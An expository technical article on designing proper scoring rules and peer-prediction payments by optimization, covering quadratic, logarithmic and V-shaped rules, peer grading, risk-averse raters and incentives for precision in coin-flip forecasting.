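# Designing scoring rules and peer prediction payments by optimization

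## Proper scoring rules, signals and effort

A scoring rule is a formula for paying someone for a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists have used scoring rules for decades to rank and reward forecasters. Peer prediction is used when the outcome never becomes known, and pays for each report according to how it compares with others. Many formulas of both kinds make honest reporting the best strategy, but they differ widely in how much they reward effort. Designing a payment by optimization means specifying what the buyer wants from it and computing which of these formulas best achieves that.

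Suppose a school pays a rater to state the probability that a student's answer is correct. The school wants the rater to read the answer before judging it and to report what she really thinks. A payment can encourage her to report honestly without giving her enough reason to read the answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy considered both goals in 1956, in one of the founding papers of the field. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities and runs the costly experiments that the buyer would run in the weatherman's position.

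### Payments that make honesty optimal

The outcome x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The rater reports a probability r that x = 1, and her true belief is p. A scoring rule S(r, x) sets the payment for each report and outcome.

The obvious scoring rule is linear, and it rewards exaggeration. It pays r if the answer is correct and 1 − r if it is not, where r is the probability of being correct that the rater reports. A rater who believes this probability is 0.75 expects 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 if she reports 0.75, but 0.75 if she reports 1. In general, a rater with belief p expects (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which increases with r whenever p exceeds one half, so she does best by reporting 1. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a version with three outcomes, in which a friend who believes 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects 0.54 for reporting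 those beliefs and 0.7 for reporting that sun is certain.

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)² for a report r, where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A rater with a belief of 0.75 who reports it truthfully earns 0.9375 if the answer is correct and 0.4375 if it is not, an average of 0.8125. Reporting 1 earns either 1 or 0, an average of 0.75, and reporting 0.5 always earns 0.75. A rater with belief p who reports r expects (p − r)² less than if she reported p, so any misreport lowers her expected payment, and larger misreports lower it more.

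Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if reporting one's true belief maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. (Neyman uses "proper" to mean strictly proper.) A rule that always pays the same amount is proper but not strictly proper. The same is true of the zero-one rule, which pays 1 if the outcome the rater called more likely occurs. A rater whose belief is 0.75 expects the same score from reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so she has no incentive to report her exact belief.

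The other famous strictly proper rule is logarithmic. It pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so all payments are zero or negative. It penalizes overconfidence far more harshly than the quadratic rule does. A rater who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Neyman recommends it to a buyer who cares about distinguishing very small probabilities from extremely small ones. With three or more outcomes, it is also the only proper rule, up to scaling and constants, whose score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

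Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves it proper. Forecasters often convert scores into "skill scores", which express the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the best possible improvement. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

All of this assumes a rater who cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the same belief of 0.75 to show that a risk-averse rater can prefer to misreport. On a scale of 100, the quadratic rule pays an honest rater either 93.75 or 43.75, while a report of 0.5 guarantees 75, which a sufficiently cautious rater prefers.

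### One curve for every proper rule

Every proper scoring rule can be drawn as a set of straight lines, one for each report, and most of the later mathematics uses this picture. For a fixed report r, the rater's expected payment is a straight line in her belief p, with height S(r, 0) at p = 0 and S(r, 1) at p = 1. A rater with belief p prefers the report whose line is highest at p.

Let G(p) be the expected payment of an honest rater with belief p. If the rule is proper, G is the upper edge of the bundle of lines and is therefore convex. This means that a segment joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The line for report r touches G at r and lies on or below G everywhere else. Such a line is called a supporting line, and where G is smooth it is the tangent.

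The construction also runs backwards. Start from any convex curve G on the beliefs from 0 to 1, draw the supporting line at r, and read off its heights at the two ends:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r G′(r)

where G′(r) is the slope of the line. The result is a proper rule, and a strictly proper one if G is strictly convex. The proof takes one step. A rater who believes p but reports r gets the height of r's line above p, and that line cannot rise above G. What she loses by lying is the vertical gap between the two.

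McCarthy proved this correspondence for finitely many outcomes, and in 1971 Leonard Savage made it part of the foundations of subjective probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to the real line the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it much later.

For the quadratic rule, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.75, its height is 0.8125 and its slope is 0.5. The tangent at that point reaches 0.9375 at p = 1 and 0.4375 at p = 0, the same payments as before. The line for report 1 rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. At p = 0.75 its height is 0.75, which is 0.0625 below the curve.

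The logarithmic rule has G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy. G is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to about −0.69 at p = 1/2. Its curve is vertical at both ends, so tangents near the ends are very steep. The tangent at p = 0.99 reaches about −4.6 at p = 0, and this value falls without limit as the report approaches 1.

The linear rule is not proper. Its lines all cross at (½, ½), and their upper edge is a V formed by the lines for reports 0 and 1. Every other report's line touches that edge only at the crossing point, so such a report is optimal only for someone whose belief is ½.

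Choosing a proper scoring rule amounts to choosing where G curves. The more G curves between two nearby beliefs, the more sharply the rule separates them. The quadratic rule has the same curvature at every belief, while the logarithmic rule has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which is largest near certainty. Neyman remarks that the question of which proper rule to use in a given situation has received little attention.

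### Signals and the price of looking

Before examining the item, the rater holds a prior, a belief based on general knowledge. She may then obtain a signal, a private observation that bears on the truth, and her updated belief is the posterior. In Neyman's example, 0.1% of people have a disease and a test is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1%.

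Most of what follows uses a simpler example. An item is good or bad with equal chance, so a rater's prior that it is good is 0.5. If she looks at it, she forms the right impression with probability 0.8, and her posterior is 0.8 or 0.2, each equally often. Looking has an effort cost of 0.1, in the units of the payment, which represents time and attention as much as money.

The buyer first announces the rule. The rater then decides whether to make the effort to obtain the signal, and reports a probability with or without it. Finally, the truth is revealed and the buyer pays her. The effort gain is the increase in her expected payment from obtaining the signal. It equals the average of G over the posteriors minus G at the prior. She makes the effort only if this gain at least equals her cost of effort.

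Under the quadratic rule, an informed rater expects a payment of 0.84 and an uninformed one expects 0.75. The gain of 0.09 is slightly less than the effort cost of 0.1, so the rater does not look. She reports her honest belief of 0.5 and receives 0.75, but the buyer learns nothing new. Strict properness gives her a reason to report honestly, but it does not ensure that the gain from looking exceeds the cost.

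Convexity guarantees that the gain is never negative, and a strictly convex G makes it positive for any signal that can change the rater's belief. Under the quadratic rule, the gain equals the variance of the posterior (here 0.3², or 0.09). Weak signals therefore earn little, since halving the distance that a signal typically moves the belief cuts the gain to a quarter.

So far only one person makes decisions. When nobody will ever know the truth, a rater's payment must depend on what another rater reports, so whether she should obtain her signal depends on whether the other rater obtains one. The standard tool for such cases is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each rater has a strategy, which specifies whether she obtains her signal and what she reports for each signal she might see. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no rater can raise her expected payment, net of effort cost, by changing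 only her own strategy. Each rater calculates her expectations from the common prior and any signal she has seen. Raters need not report honestly in equilibrium, and one game can have several equilibria.

### Calibration and accuracy

"Proper", "calibrated" and "accurate" mean different things, though people often use them as near-synonyms. Properness is a property of a payment rule, and one can check it without seeing any forecasts. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts and their outcomes. In a calibrated series, about 80% of the items given probability 0.8 turn out good. Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is the share of items on which the rater favoured the right side.

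The rater who never looks and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half the items are good. Her forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is how far the probabilities are concentrated away from the middle. They describe the goal of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The quadratic rule gives her an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for a rater who looks and reports 0.8 or 0.2.

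A rater who looks may be right 80% of the time but sincerely believe that she is right 95% of the time. A proper rule leads her to report 0.95 or 0.05, because those are her beliefs, so she is honest but badly calibrated. A buyer who scored only accuracy could not tell her apart from the rater who reports 0.8, since both are right 80% of the time. The quadratic rule pays her 0.8175 on average, which is 0.0225 less than it pays the other rater. A strictly proper rule therefore penalizes miscalibration, which gives her a reason to improve over time, but it cannot make a sincere belief correct.

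### Turning the choice of rule into an optimization problem

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) treat the design of a scoring rule as an optimization problem. They choose the payments that maximize the effort gain, subject to the rule being proper and the payments lying between 0 and 1. Their motivation was peer grading, in which students mark each other's work. Students learn from marking only if they put effort into it, and the classical rules had failed to get them to do so. The buyer doesn't need to know the effort cost. Even if it varies from rater to rater, the rule with the largest effort gain is also the one under which the most raters choose to look.

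Without a cap on payments, no proper rule gives the strongest incentive, because multiplying a rule by a constant greater than one keeps it proper and increases the effort gain. Doubling the quadratic rule doubles the effort gain in the example to 0.18, which comfortably covers the cost, and multiplying the rule by a thousand would cover almost any cost. Li and colleagues add that the objective has to be the difference between informed and uninformed pay. Maximizing informed pay alone would produce a rule that pays everyone nearly the full amount whatever they report.

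Liu and Saona explain that the limits should hold in every outcome, because a cap on the average would still allow enormous payments in unlikely cases. The lower limit ensures that the rater never owes the buyer money. McCarthy's original solution had no lower limit. He proposed, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business that depended on the weather, combined with a fair side bet at the prior probabilities. An owner gains from good information exactly what the business gains, so he runs the right experiments. But he has to be able to afford the business, and McCarthy conceded in his letter that a contractor who cannot may be impossible to motivate fully. The logarithmic rule also exceeds any finite budget, because its payments can reach minus infinity. If reports are confined to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 and the rule is scaled down until its payments span one unit, its effort gain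 in the example is about 0.04, less than half that of the quadratic rule.

In the yes/no case, the designer loses nothing by requiring a proper rule. If a rule gives the rater a best report at each belief, truthful or not, the designer can replace it with one that pays, for each honestly reported belief, what that best report earned. The payments and the incentive to look stay the same. Requiring strict properness also makes little difference, because mixing in a tiny share of a strictly proper rule breaks ties with negligible loss.

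In the running example the whole problem fits on a page. The rater can hold three beliefs, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and there are two outcomes, so the designer has six payments to choose. The effort gain is a weighted sum of the six:

½ [0.8 S(0.8, 1) + 0.2 S(0.8, 0)] + ½ [0.2 S(0.2, 1) + 0.8 S(0.2, 0)] − [0.5 S(0.5, 1) + 0.5 S(0.5, 0)]

Requiring honest reports adds six inequalities, because at each of the three beliefs the true report must earn at least as much as either of the other two. The limits add twelve more, a floor and a ceiling for each payment. Because the probabilities are known, the objective and all the constraints are linear in the payments, meaning that the payments are only multiplied by constants and added up. Such a problem is called a linear program, and standard software solves it quickly even with many thousands of unknowns.

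If every belief from 0 to 1 is possible, the optimization varies the curve G itself. Li and colleagues show that the payment limits then reduce to two conditions: in each outcome, a rater who was certain and right may earn at most one unit more than a rater who was certain and wrong. The quadratic rule already uses that full unit in both outcomes, so improving on its 0.09 requires moving the bend in the curve. It is best to put all of the bend at the prior, which changes G from a bowl shape to a V shape.

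## The scoring rule that pays most for one act of effort

Let m be the rater's prior, r the posterior she will hold after looking, and E the average over everything she might see. Her possible posteriors average out to the prior, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief, she would already have raised it. The effort gain is E[G(r)] − G(m). The slides of the *WINE 25 proper tutorial* (2025), from a conference on internet economics, describe this as the gap in Jensen's inequality, the theorem that a convex curve is on average at least as high as it is at the average point. The gap is zero if G is straight and widens as G bends more sharply around the prior.

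Li and colleagues look for the curve with the widest gap:

maximize E[G(r)] − G(m) over convex curves G

subject to S(1, 1) − S(0, 1) ≤ 1 and S(0, 0) − S(1, 0) ≤ 1

The two inequalities limit only the differences between payments, but the buyer can then fit the payments between 0 and 1 by adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. This adds a straight line to G, and the average of a straight line over the posteriors equals its height at the prior, so the effort gain doesn't change.

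### Why the best curve is a V

We can replace any curve G that meets the payment limits with two straight segments, one joining its points at beliefs 0 and m and the other joining its points at m and 1. A convex curve never rises above its chords, so the new curve is at least as high as G at every posterior, and the two are equal at m. A rater who looks therefore expects at least as much pay as before and a rater who doesn't look expects the same, so the effort gain cannot fall.

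The payments also stay within the limits. When the item is good, the highest payment is the curve's height at p = 1, which has not changed. The lowest payment goes to a rater who reported 0, and it equals the height at p = 1 of the line tangent to the curve at p = 0. The new segment's slope at p = 0 is at least as large as G's, so this line reaches the same height or higher, and the gap between the highest and lowest payments does not grow. When the item is bad, the same argument applies with p = 0 and p = 1 swapped. So for every allowed curve there is an allowed V, possibly tilted, with its tip at the prior and at least as large a gain.

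It remains to find the widest V. Let a be the slope of the left arm and b the slope of the right arm. If both arms continue as straight lines across the whole range, they are (b − a)(1 − m) apart at p = 1 and (b − a)m apart at p = 0. Neither distance may exceed 1, so b − a can be at most 1/max(m, 1 − m). Upward and downward moves in belief balance on average, which makes the gain of a V equal to b − a times the average upward move. The best possible gain is therefore

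E[max(r − m, 0)] / max(m, 1 − m)

In the running example, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8 half the time, so the average upward move is 0.15 and the largest possible gain is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The zero-one rule achieves this gain because she is right 80% of the time if she looks and 50% if she guesses. The gain is three times her effort cost of 0.1, while the quadratic rule's gain of 0.09 was slightly less than that cost.

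The V-shaped rule's relative advantage over the quadratic rule grows as the signal weakens. If looking moved the belief only from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45, the gain would be 0.05 under the V-shaped rule and 0.0025 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule achieves at least σ times the best gain, where σ is the standard deviation of the posterior. The quadratic rule is therefore a decent choice when looking settles most of the question, but a poor one when looking helps only a little.

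Li and colleagues credit the V shape to Luis Zermeno, who found in 2011 that a V-shaped rule has the lowest expected payment for a buyer who knows the effort cost. They also show that the best rule is still V-shaped when the cap applies to the average payment and no single payment may be negative.

### Grading work that usually passes

In peer grading, most submissions usually meet any given criterion. Suppose that 80% pass, so a student's prior that a submission passes is 0.8. If she reads it, her belief rises to 0.9 with probability 0.8 and falls to 0.4 with probability 0.2. The average upward move is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Reading therefore raises her expected score by 0.08/0.8 = 0.10 under the best rule, compared with 0.04, the variance of her posterior, under the quadratic rule.

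The optimal rule gives the student a choice between two bets. If she reports a probability of passing below 0.8, she bets on "fail" and receives 1 if the submission fails and nothing if it passes. If she reports 0.8 or more, she bets on "pass" and receives 0.25 if it passes and nothing if it fails. Without reading the submission, she expects 0.2 from either bet, since 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If reading it leads her to a belief of 0.9, she expects 0.225 from betting on "pass". If it leads her to a belief of 0.4, she expects 0.6 from betting on "fail". Weighted by how often each belief arises, her expected score after reading is 0.30.

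| Rule | Average pay without reading | Average pay after reading | Effort gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Zero-one | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Optimal bets | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimal bets, plus 0.75 whenever the submission passes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The zero-one rule was optimal when the prior was 0.5, but here it does no better than the quadratic rule. The tip of its V is at 0.5, and a student who always answers "pass" already earns 0.80. The optimal bets remove the advantage of always answering "pass" by paying four times as much for a correct "fail", which matches the four-to-one odds of passing. Li and colleagues interpret this as a reward for spotting the less common mistakes. The bets in the table's third row also cost the school about a third as much as the quadratic rule and provide two and a half times the incentive.

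No rule with payments between 0 and 1 can pay a student more than 0.10 extra on average for reading here. A student who reads will report 0.9 on 90% of the passing submissions and 40% of the failing ones, and 0.4 on the rest. A student who doesn't read can report 0.9 at random nine times in ten and 0.4 otherwise. On passing submissions the two students' reports have the same distribution, so they earn the same on average. On failing submissions, which make up a fifth of the total, the reader reports 0.4 in 60% of cases and the guesser in 10%. That difference of 50 percentage points can raise the reader's average payment by at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10.

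By the same reasoning, any rule can offer only a small gain when failures are rare. Even if reading reveals the truth with certainty, the largest possible gain is the smaller of m and 1 − m. It is 0.5 for an even prior, 0.2 for a pass rate of 80%, and only 0.05 for a pass rate of 95%. A school that wants students to check carefully for a mistake found in one submission in twenty will have to raise the maximum payment.

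The optimal bets depend only on the pass rate, which the school can estimate from past grades, so it does not need to know how informative reading is. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) covers designers who know less about the rater's information.

### More than two outcomes

The V-shaped rule also works when the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as a mark. As the Li and colleagues poster describes it, the rule asks the rater only whether they expect the mark to be above or below the prior average. The score then changes in a straight line with the actual mark, rising if the rater said above and falling if they said below. This rule has the largest gain among rules that ask only for the expected mark.

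But asking only for the expected mark can lose most of the available incentive. Suppose a submission earns 0.49 or 0.51 with probability 0.495 each, and 0 or 1 with probability 0.005 each. Reading it reveals the mark exactly. The V-shaped rule for the expected mark then has a gain of only about 0.015, because reading usually changes the expectation by 0.01, while a bet on whether the mark is above or below one half has a gain of 0.5. Li and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the loss from eliciting only an average has no upper limit.

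The design problem is harder when the buyer asks for a probability for every possible outcome. With three or more outcomes, G is a surface, and replacing it with chords through the prior can break the payment limits. But if the rater has only finitely many possible posteriors, the buyer can find the best rule with a linear program.

The linear program assigns one straight line to each posterior on the list, one to the prior, and one to certainty in each outcome. (With three or more outcomes, these are flat planes.) The unknowns are the slopes and heights of the lines. The constraints require the line assigned to each of these beliefs to be the highest line at that belief. They also require that, at certainty in any outcome, the line assigned to that outcome is at most one unit above every other line. The objective is to maximize the average height at the posteriors minus the height at the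 prior. The upper edge of the resulting lines gives G for every belief, including those not on the list, so the scoring rule is proper everywhere.

The peer-grading example needs five lines with two unknowns each. A question with ten outcomes and a thousand possible posteriors needs about 11,000 unknowns and a million inequalities. The computing time is polynomial in the numbers of outcomes and posteriors.

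Li and colleagues proved this result by showing that designing a scoring rule is equivalent to a known problem in auction theory. Suppose a bidder values an item at r and chooses from a menu of options, each offering a quantity x of the item at a price t. Her benefit from an option is xr − t, which is a straight line in r, like the expected payment for a report. The slope of a report's line corresponds to the quantity, and its height at r = 0 to the negative of the price. Honest reporting corresponds to each bidder preferring the option designed for her value. The payment limits become a limit on how much a bidder with an extreme value can lose by taking the wrong option. This equivalence let them adapt a method that Briest and colleagues had developed for pricing lotteries. A seller maximizes revenue, whereas the designer of a scoring rule maximizes the difference between bidders' average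 benefit and the benefit of a bidder with the average value.

The program needs the full list of posteriors and their probabilities, which a buyer will rarely have. According to Liu and Saona, the 2025 revision of the same paper gives the optimal rule a simpler form that again consists of bets. The rater chooses a payment between 0 and 1 for each outcome, within a budget that limits the average payment at the prior probabilities to β. Suppose that "good", "fair" and "poor" have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that β is 0.4, and that the rater's posterior is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. She spends first on "fair", whose probability has risen by the largest proportion, and a full payment of 1 there uses 0.3 of the budget. The remaining 0.1 buys a payment of 0.5 on "poor". Her expected payment is 0.65, compared with 0.4 for a rater who did not look. The buyer has to choose only β, although the best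 choice still depends on the posteriors. With a pass rate of 0.8 and a β of 0.2, the rule reduces to the two bets on "fail" and "pass".

### What the buyer learns

The V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. In the peer-grading example, every report below 0.8 produces the same bet, so a student with a belief of 0.4 earns the same whether she reports 0, 0.4 or 0.79. The school can learn from her report only which side of 0.8 her belief is on. Even that may be unreliable, because a student who has not read the submission expects to earn 0.2 from either bet and loses nothing by reporting 0.3, as if she had found a mistake.

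As before, mixing in a small share of a strictly proper rule fixes this. According to *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), the strictly proper rules form the interior of the set of proper rules, so every proper rule has strictly proper rules arbitrarily close to it. If the school pays 95% of the optimal bets plus 5% of the quadratic rule, the gain falls only from 0.100 to 0.097, and the student's true belief becomes her unique best report.

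Li and colleagues treat this loss as negligible, which is right for a rater who responds to any difference in pay. Under the 95–5 mixture, though, a student who believes 0.4 and reports 0.5 loses 0.0005 on average, and few people would work out an exact probability to avoid that loss. An equal mixture raises the penalty to 0.005 but lowers the gain to 0.07. A school that needs precise probabilities therefore has to give up some of the incentive to read, and the theorem about the V-shaped rule does not determine how much precision is worth.

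The other strong premise is that effort is all or nothing. The student either makes a fixed effort and receives one signal of known quality, or makes no effort and receives no signal. If she can also choose how carefully to read, the straight arms of the V can leave her no incentive to read further. Once a quick read has moved her belief to 0.9, a second read that could only move it to 0.85 or 0.95 adds nothing to her expected payment, because the V is straight between those beliefs. Paying for different levels of effort therefore calls for a different curve.

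### Raters who dislike risk

The quadratic rule can lead risk-averse raters to misreport, so Liu and Saona redesign the payments for them. They assume a rater values a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. Her certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure payment she values as much as the gamble. For a coin flip between 0 and 1, it is 0.415 when θ is 0.69 (ln 2) and about 0.26 when θ is 2.3. With this utility, a fixed effort cost lowers the certainty equivalent by exactly that cost, so the effort gain is still a sum of money, equal to the certainty equivalent with the signal minus the certainty equivalent without it.

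Under the quadratic rule, a rater with a belief of 0.75 prefers reporting 0.5 to reporting honestly once her risk aversion θ exceeds about 2.3. Milder risk aversion also distorts her report, and at θ = 0.69 her best report is about 0.70.

The repair uses the same picture of straight lines, turned upside down. The rater wants the average of e^(−θS) to be as low as possible. For each report, this average is a straight line in her belief, and she picks the lowest line. The lower edge of a bundle of lines is concave, so a rule is proper for her exactly when its transformed payments e^(−θS) are the supporting lines of a positive concave curve H:

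S(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[H(r) + H′(r)(x − r)]

A buyer who already has a proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 can adjust it for the rater's risk aversion θ by replacing each payment s with −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))s]. This is the rater's certainty equivalent for a lottery ticket that wins 1 with probability s. At θ = 0.69, the quadratic rule's payments for a report of 0.75 change from 0.9375 and 0.4375 to about 0.913 and 0.356, and the sure payment for reporting 0.5 drops from 0.75 to 0.678. The honest report of 0.75 now has a certainty equivalent of 0.752, so she prefers it to the sure 0.678.

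The buyer maximizes the effort gain by making H as low as possible at the posteriors relative to its height at the prior. Replacing H with its two chords through the prior lowers it everywhere else and keeps the payments within the limits. The best curve is therefore an inverted V with its peak at the prior, and its slopes depend only on the prior and θ.

The last two rows of the peer-grading table are equally good for a risk-neutral rater but not for a risk-averse one. If the school converts both rules for a student with θ = 0.69, the gain is about 0.126 for the version that adds 0.75 whenever the submission passes, and about 0.082 for the version without that addition. Reading raises her overall chance of winning the lottery from 0.8 to 0.9 under the first version, which reduces her risk, and from 0.2 to 0.3 under the second, which increases it. Liu and Saona prove that the version with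 the larger payments is the one to convert, whatever the value of θ.

Risk aversion can slightly strengthen the incentive to look. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, the prior is 0.5, looking moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25, and the rule is zero-one. The gain from looking is 0.25 for a risk-neutral rater and 0.263 at risk aversion θ = 0.69, because looking makes her payment less risky as well as higher on average. The gain peaks about 5% above the risk-neutral level, then falls to about 0.14 at θ = 5 and towards zero as θ grows further. An extremely risk-averse rater considers only the worst case, and she may receive nothing whether she looks or not.

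All of this requires the buyer to know θ. Liu and Saona show that only two kinds of rule are proper for every θ, apart from details at reports of exactly 0 or 1. In one kind, the payment does not depend on the report. The other pays a fixed amount if the outcome the rater called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount otherwise. The zero-one rule is of the second kind, so at a prior of 0.5 the best rule for a risk-neutral rater is also best for any risk-averse one. At a prior of 0.8, the simple bets on "fail" and "pass" are not proper for every θ. A student with θ = 0.69 would switch to the "fail" bet only when her belief fell below about 0.76, because that bet is the riskier of the two. The school can avoid needing to know θ by paying in actual lottery tickets, so that a student's score is her probability of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the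 prize to nothing will then want the highest chance of winning it, however much she dislikes risk.

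## Paying for precision when effort comes in degrees

The V-shaped rule gives the strongest incentive for a single act of effort, but many forecasters can keep gathering evidence. The buyer then wants precise reports, meaning ones close to the probability that unlimited evidence would support. Honest and calibrated reports can still be imprecise, like those of the rater who never looks and always reports 0.5.

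### Flipping a coin before forecasting it

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) model this with a coin whose probability of heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer will flip the coin once tomorrow. An expert can flip it as often as she likes today, at a cost of c per flip, before reporting her estimate of the probability of heads. Similarly, a weather service runs a forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run takes computing time, and the share of runs that produce rain is roughly the forecast probability of rain.

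The straight arms of the V-shaped rule give her no immediate reward for a second flip, just as they gave none for the second read in peer grading, so G has to curve at every belief she might reach.

The amount of curvature determines how often she flips. After n flips with k heads, her belief q is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more flip raises it by (1 − q)/(n + 3) or lowers it by q/(n + 3), so the average squared move is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². The effort gain from a small move is about half the curvature times the average squared move. She therefore stops when

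G″(q) q(1 − q) / 2n² ≈ c, which gives n ≈ √[q(1 − q) G″(q) / 2c]

Each flip moves the belief less than the one before, and the gain from another flip falls as 1/n², so the number of flips grows only as c^(−1/2) as the cost per flip, c, falls. Under the quadratic rule with payments between 0 and 1, whose curvature is 2 everywhere, an expert with a nearly fair coin flips about 50 times if each flip costs 0.0001, and about 100 times if each costs a quarter of that.

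Her error shrinks more slowly still. For a coin of bias x, the standard deviation of her estimate is √[x(1 − x)/n]. It falls from about 0.07 to 0.05 when she goes from 50 flips to 100. Substituting the formula for n gives

standard deviation ≈ (2c)^(1/4) × [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4)

To halve the error, the buyer must either cut the cost of a flip to a sixteenth of its current level or multiply all the payments by sixteen.

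This calculation assumes the expert looks only one flip ahead. An expert who plans further might make a flip whose immediate expected gain is less than its cost, but Neyman and colleagues prove that planning increases the number of flips by a negligible fraction when c is small. Their proof requires that G curve everywhere and that its curvature not change too abruptly, which the standard rules satisfy.

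### The incentivization index

The average absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. Averaging over all biases, the expert's expected error is approximately 0.95 c^(1/4) times

∫₀¹ [x(1 − x)/G″(x)]^(1/4) dx

Neyman and colleagues call this integral the incentivization index. If one rule has a lower index than another, it has a lower expected error at every sufficiently small cost.

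The comparison needs a common scale because multiplying a rule by a constant greater than 1 lowers its index. Neyman and colleagues normalize each rule so that an expert who never flips expects zero and one who knows the bias exactly earns 1 on average. The quadratic rule then has G(x) = 12(x − ½)² and a curvature of 24, so its index is 0.618/24^(1/4), or 0.279. The logarithmic rule has a curvature of about 5.18/[x(1 − x)], so its index is 0.393/5.18^(1/4), or 0.260. Both indices match those in the paper.

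Under the logarithmic rule, x(1 − x)G″(x) is constant, so the expert flips about equally often whatever the coin's bias. Under the quadratic rule, she flips more the closer the coin is to fair.

The best rule puts curvature where it buys the most precision for the average payment it adds. Consider a bend at some x above one half, matched by one at 1 − x. It raises the payment only for coins more extreme than x, and the increase in the average is proportional to (1 − x)². Curvature near certainty is therefore cheap. Balancing this price against the reduction in error gives

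G″(x) ∝ x^(1/5) (1 − x)^(−7/5) for x ≥ ½, mirrored below ½

This rule has an index of 0.253. Error depends on the fourth root of the payments, so even with this small advantage, matching the rule's precision would cost about 13% more with the logarithmic rule and 49% more with the quadratic rule.

A buyer who especially wants to avoid large errors will want a different scoring rule. Neyman and colleagues repeat the optimization for the expected square of the error, its fourth power, and so on. As the power grows, the optimal rule flattens near 0 and 1 and steepens in the middle, until the spread of errors is the same for every coin. The logarithmic rule is close to optimal for the fourth power, and the quadratic rule is close to optimal for about the sixteenth.

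These results are exact only in the limit as the cost of a flip approaches zero, so Neyman and colleagues also simulated the expert 100,000 times at each of several costs. The table shows the average error, with the average number of flips in brackets.

| Cost per flip | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.162 (2.3) | 0.161 (2.3) | 0.155 (2.7) |
| 0.03 | 0.114 (6.1) | 0.109 (6.7) | 0.111 (7.2) |
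| 0.01 | 0.085 (12.0) | 0.082 (13.3) | 0.080 (15.3) |
| 0.001 | 0.047 (41.6) | 0.045 (47.5) | 0.043 (57.5) |
| 0.00003 | 0.0196 (247) | 0.0184 (290) | 0.0177 (356) |

The errors are 8% to 16% larger than the formula predicts at a cost of 0.1, and within 2% of the prediction at 0.001. The rules rank in the predicted order at every cost in the table except 0.03, where the logarithmic rule beats the "optimal" one. With only about seven flips, the limit is a rough guide.

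### How the payment limit changes the answer

The ranking also depends on limiting the average payment but not individual payments. On this scale, the quadratic rule pays an expert 3 for being certain and right and charges 9 for being certain and wrong. Payments under the logarithmic and optimal rules have no lower limit.

Suppose instead that every payment must lie between 0 and 1, as in the problem that the V-shaped rule solves. For a symmetric rule, this limits the total curvature of G to 2, and curvature counts equally toward that limit wherever it is placed. The logarithmic rule is excluded because its total curvature is infinite. Repeating the balancing argument gives a best curvature proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(1/5), which is nearly constant except close to 0 and 1. The quadratic rule, which looked poor under a limit on the average payment, has constant curvature, and by the same formula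 its error is only about 0.3% above the lowest possible.

### Forecasting a number

Many forecasters report a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, that the buyer later observes. Neyman and colleagues credit Kent Osband with the first study, in 1989, of scoring rules as an incentive to gather more information. In his model, the forecaster can increase her precision, the inverse of her forecast's variance, at a constant cost per unit. The buyer wants to keep both the squared error of the forecast and the payment low. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) describes Osband's optimal payment as a quadratic term in the error of the report plus a linear term in the error of the initial belief.

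A simplified version shows why a quadratic payment suits this buyer. Suppose the forecaster receives a fixed fee minus b times her squared error, and precision h costs her kh. Her expected penalty is b/h, so she chooses h = √(b/k). If b = 1, she bears exactly the buyer's loss and chooses the precision the buyer would choose in her place. This is McCarthy's idea of selling the weatherman the business, and it has the same drawback that the forecaster must be able to pay a penalty with no upper limit.

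Wu caps the payments and gets a very different rule. The forecaster sees the true value plus symmetric noise, which she can reduce with more effort. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the highest possible precision and has no use for unspent money, as with a grant whose unspent part must be returned. The best rule then pays the forecaster the whole budget if her report is within a distance d of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

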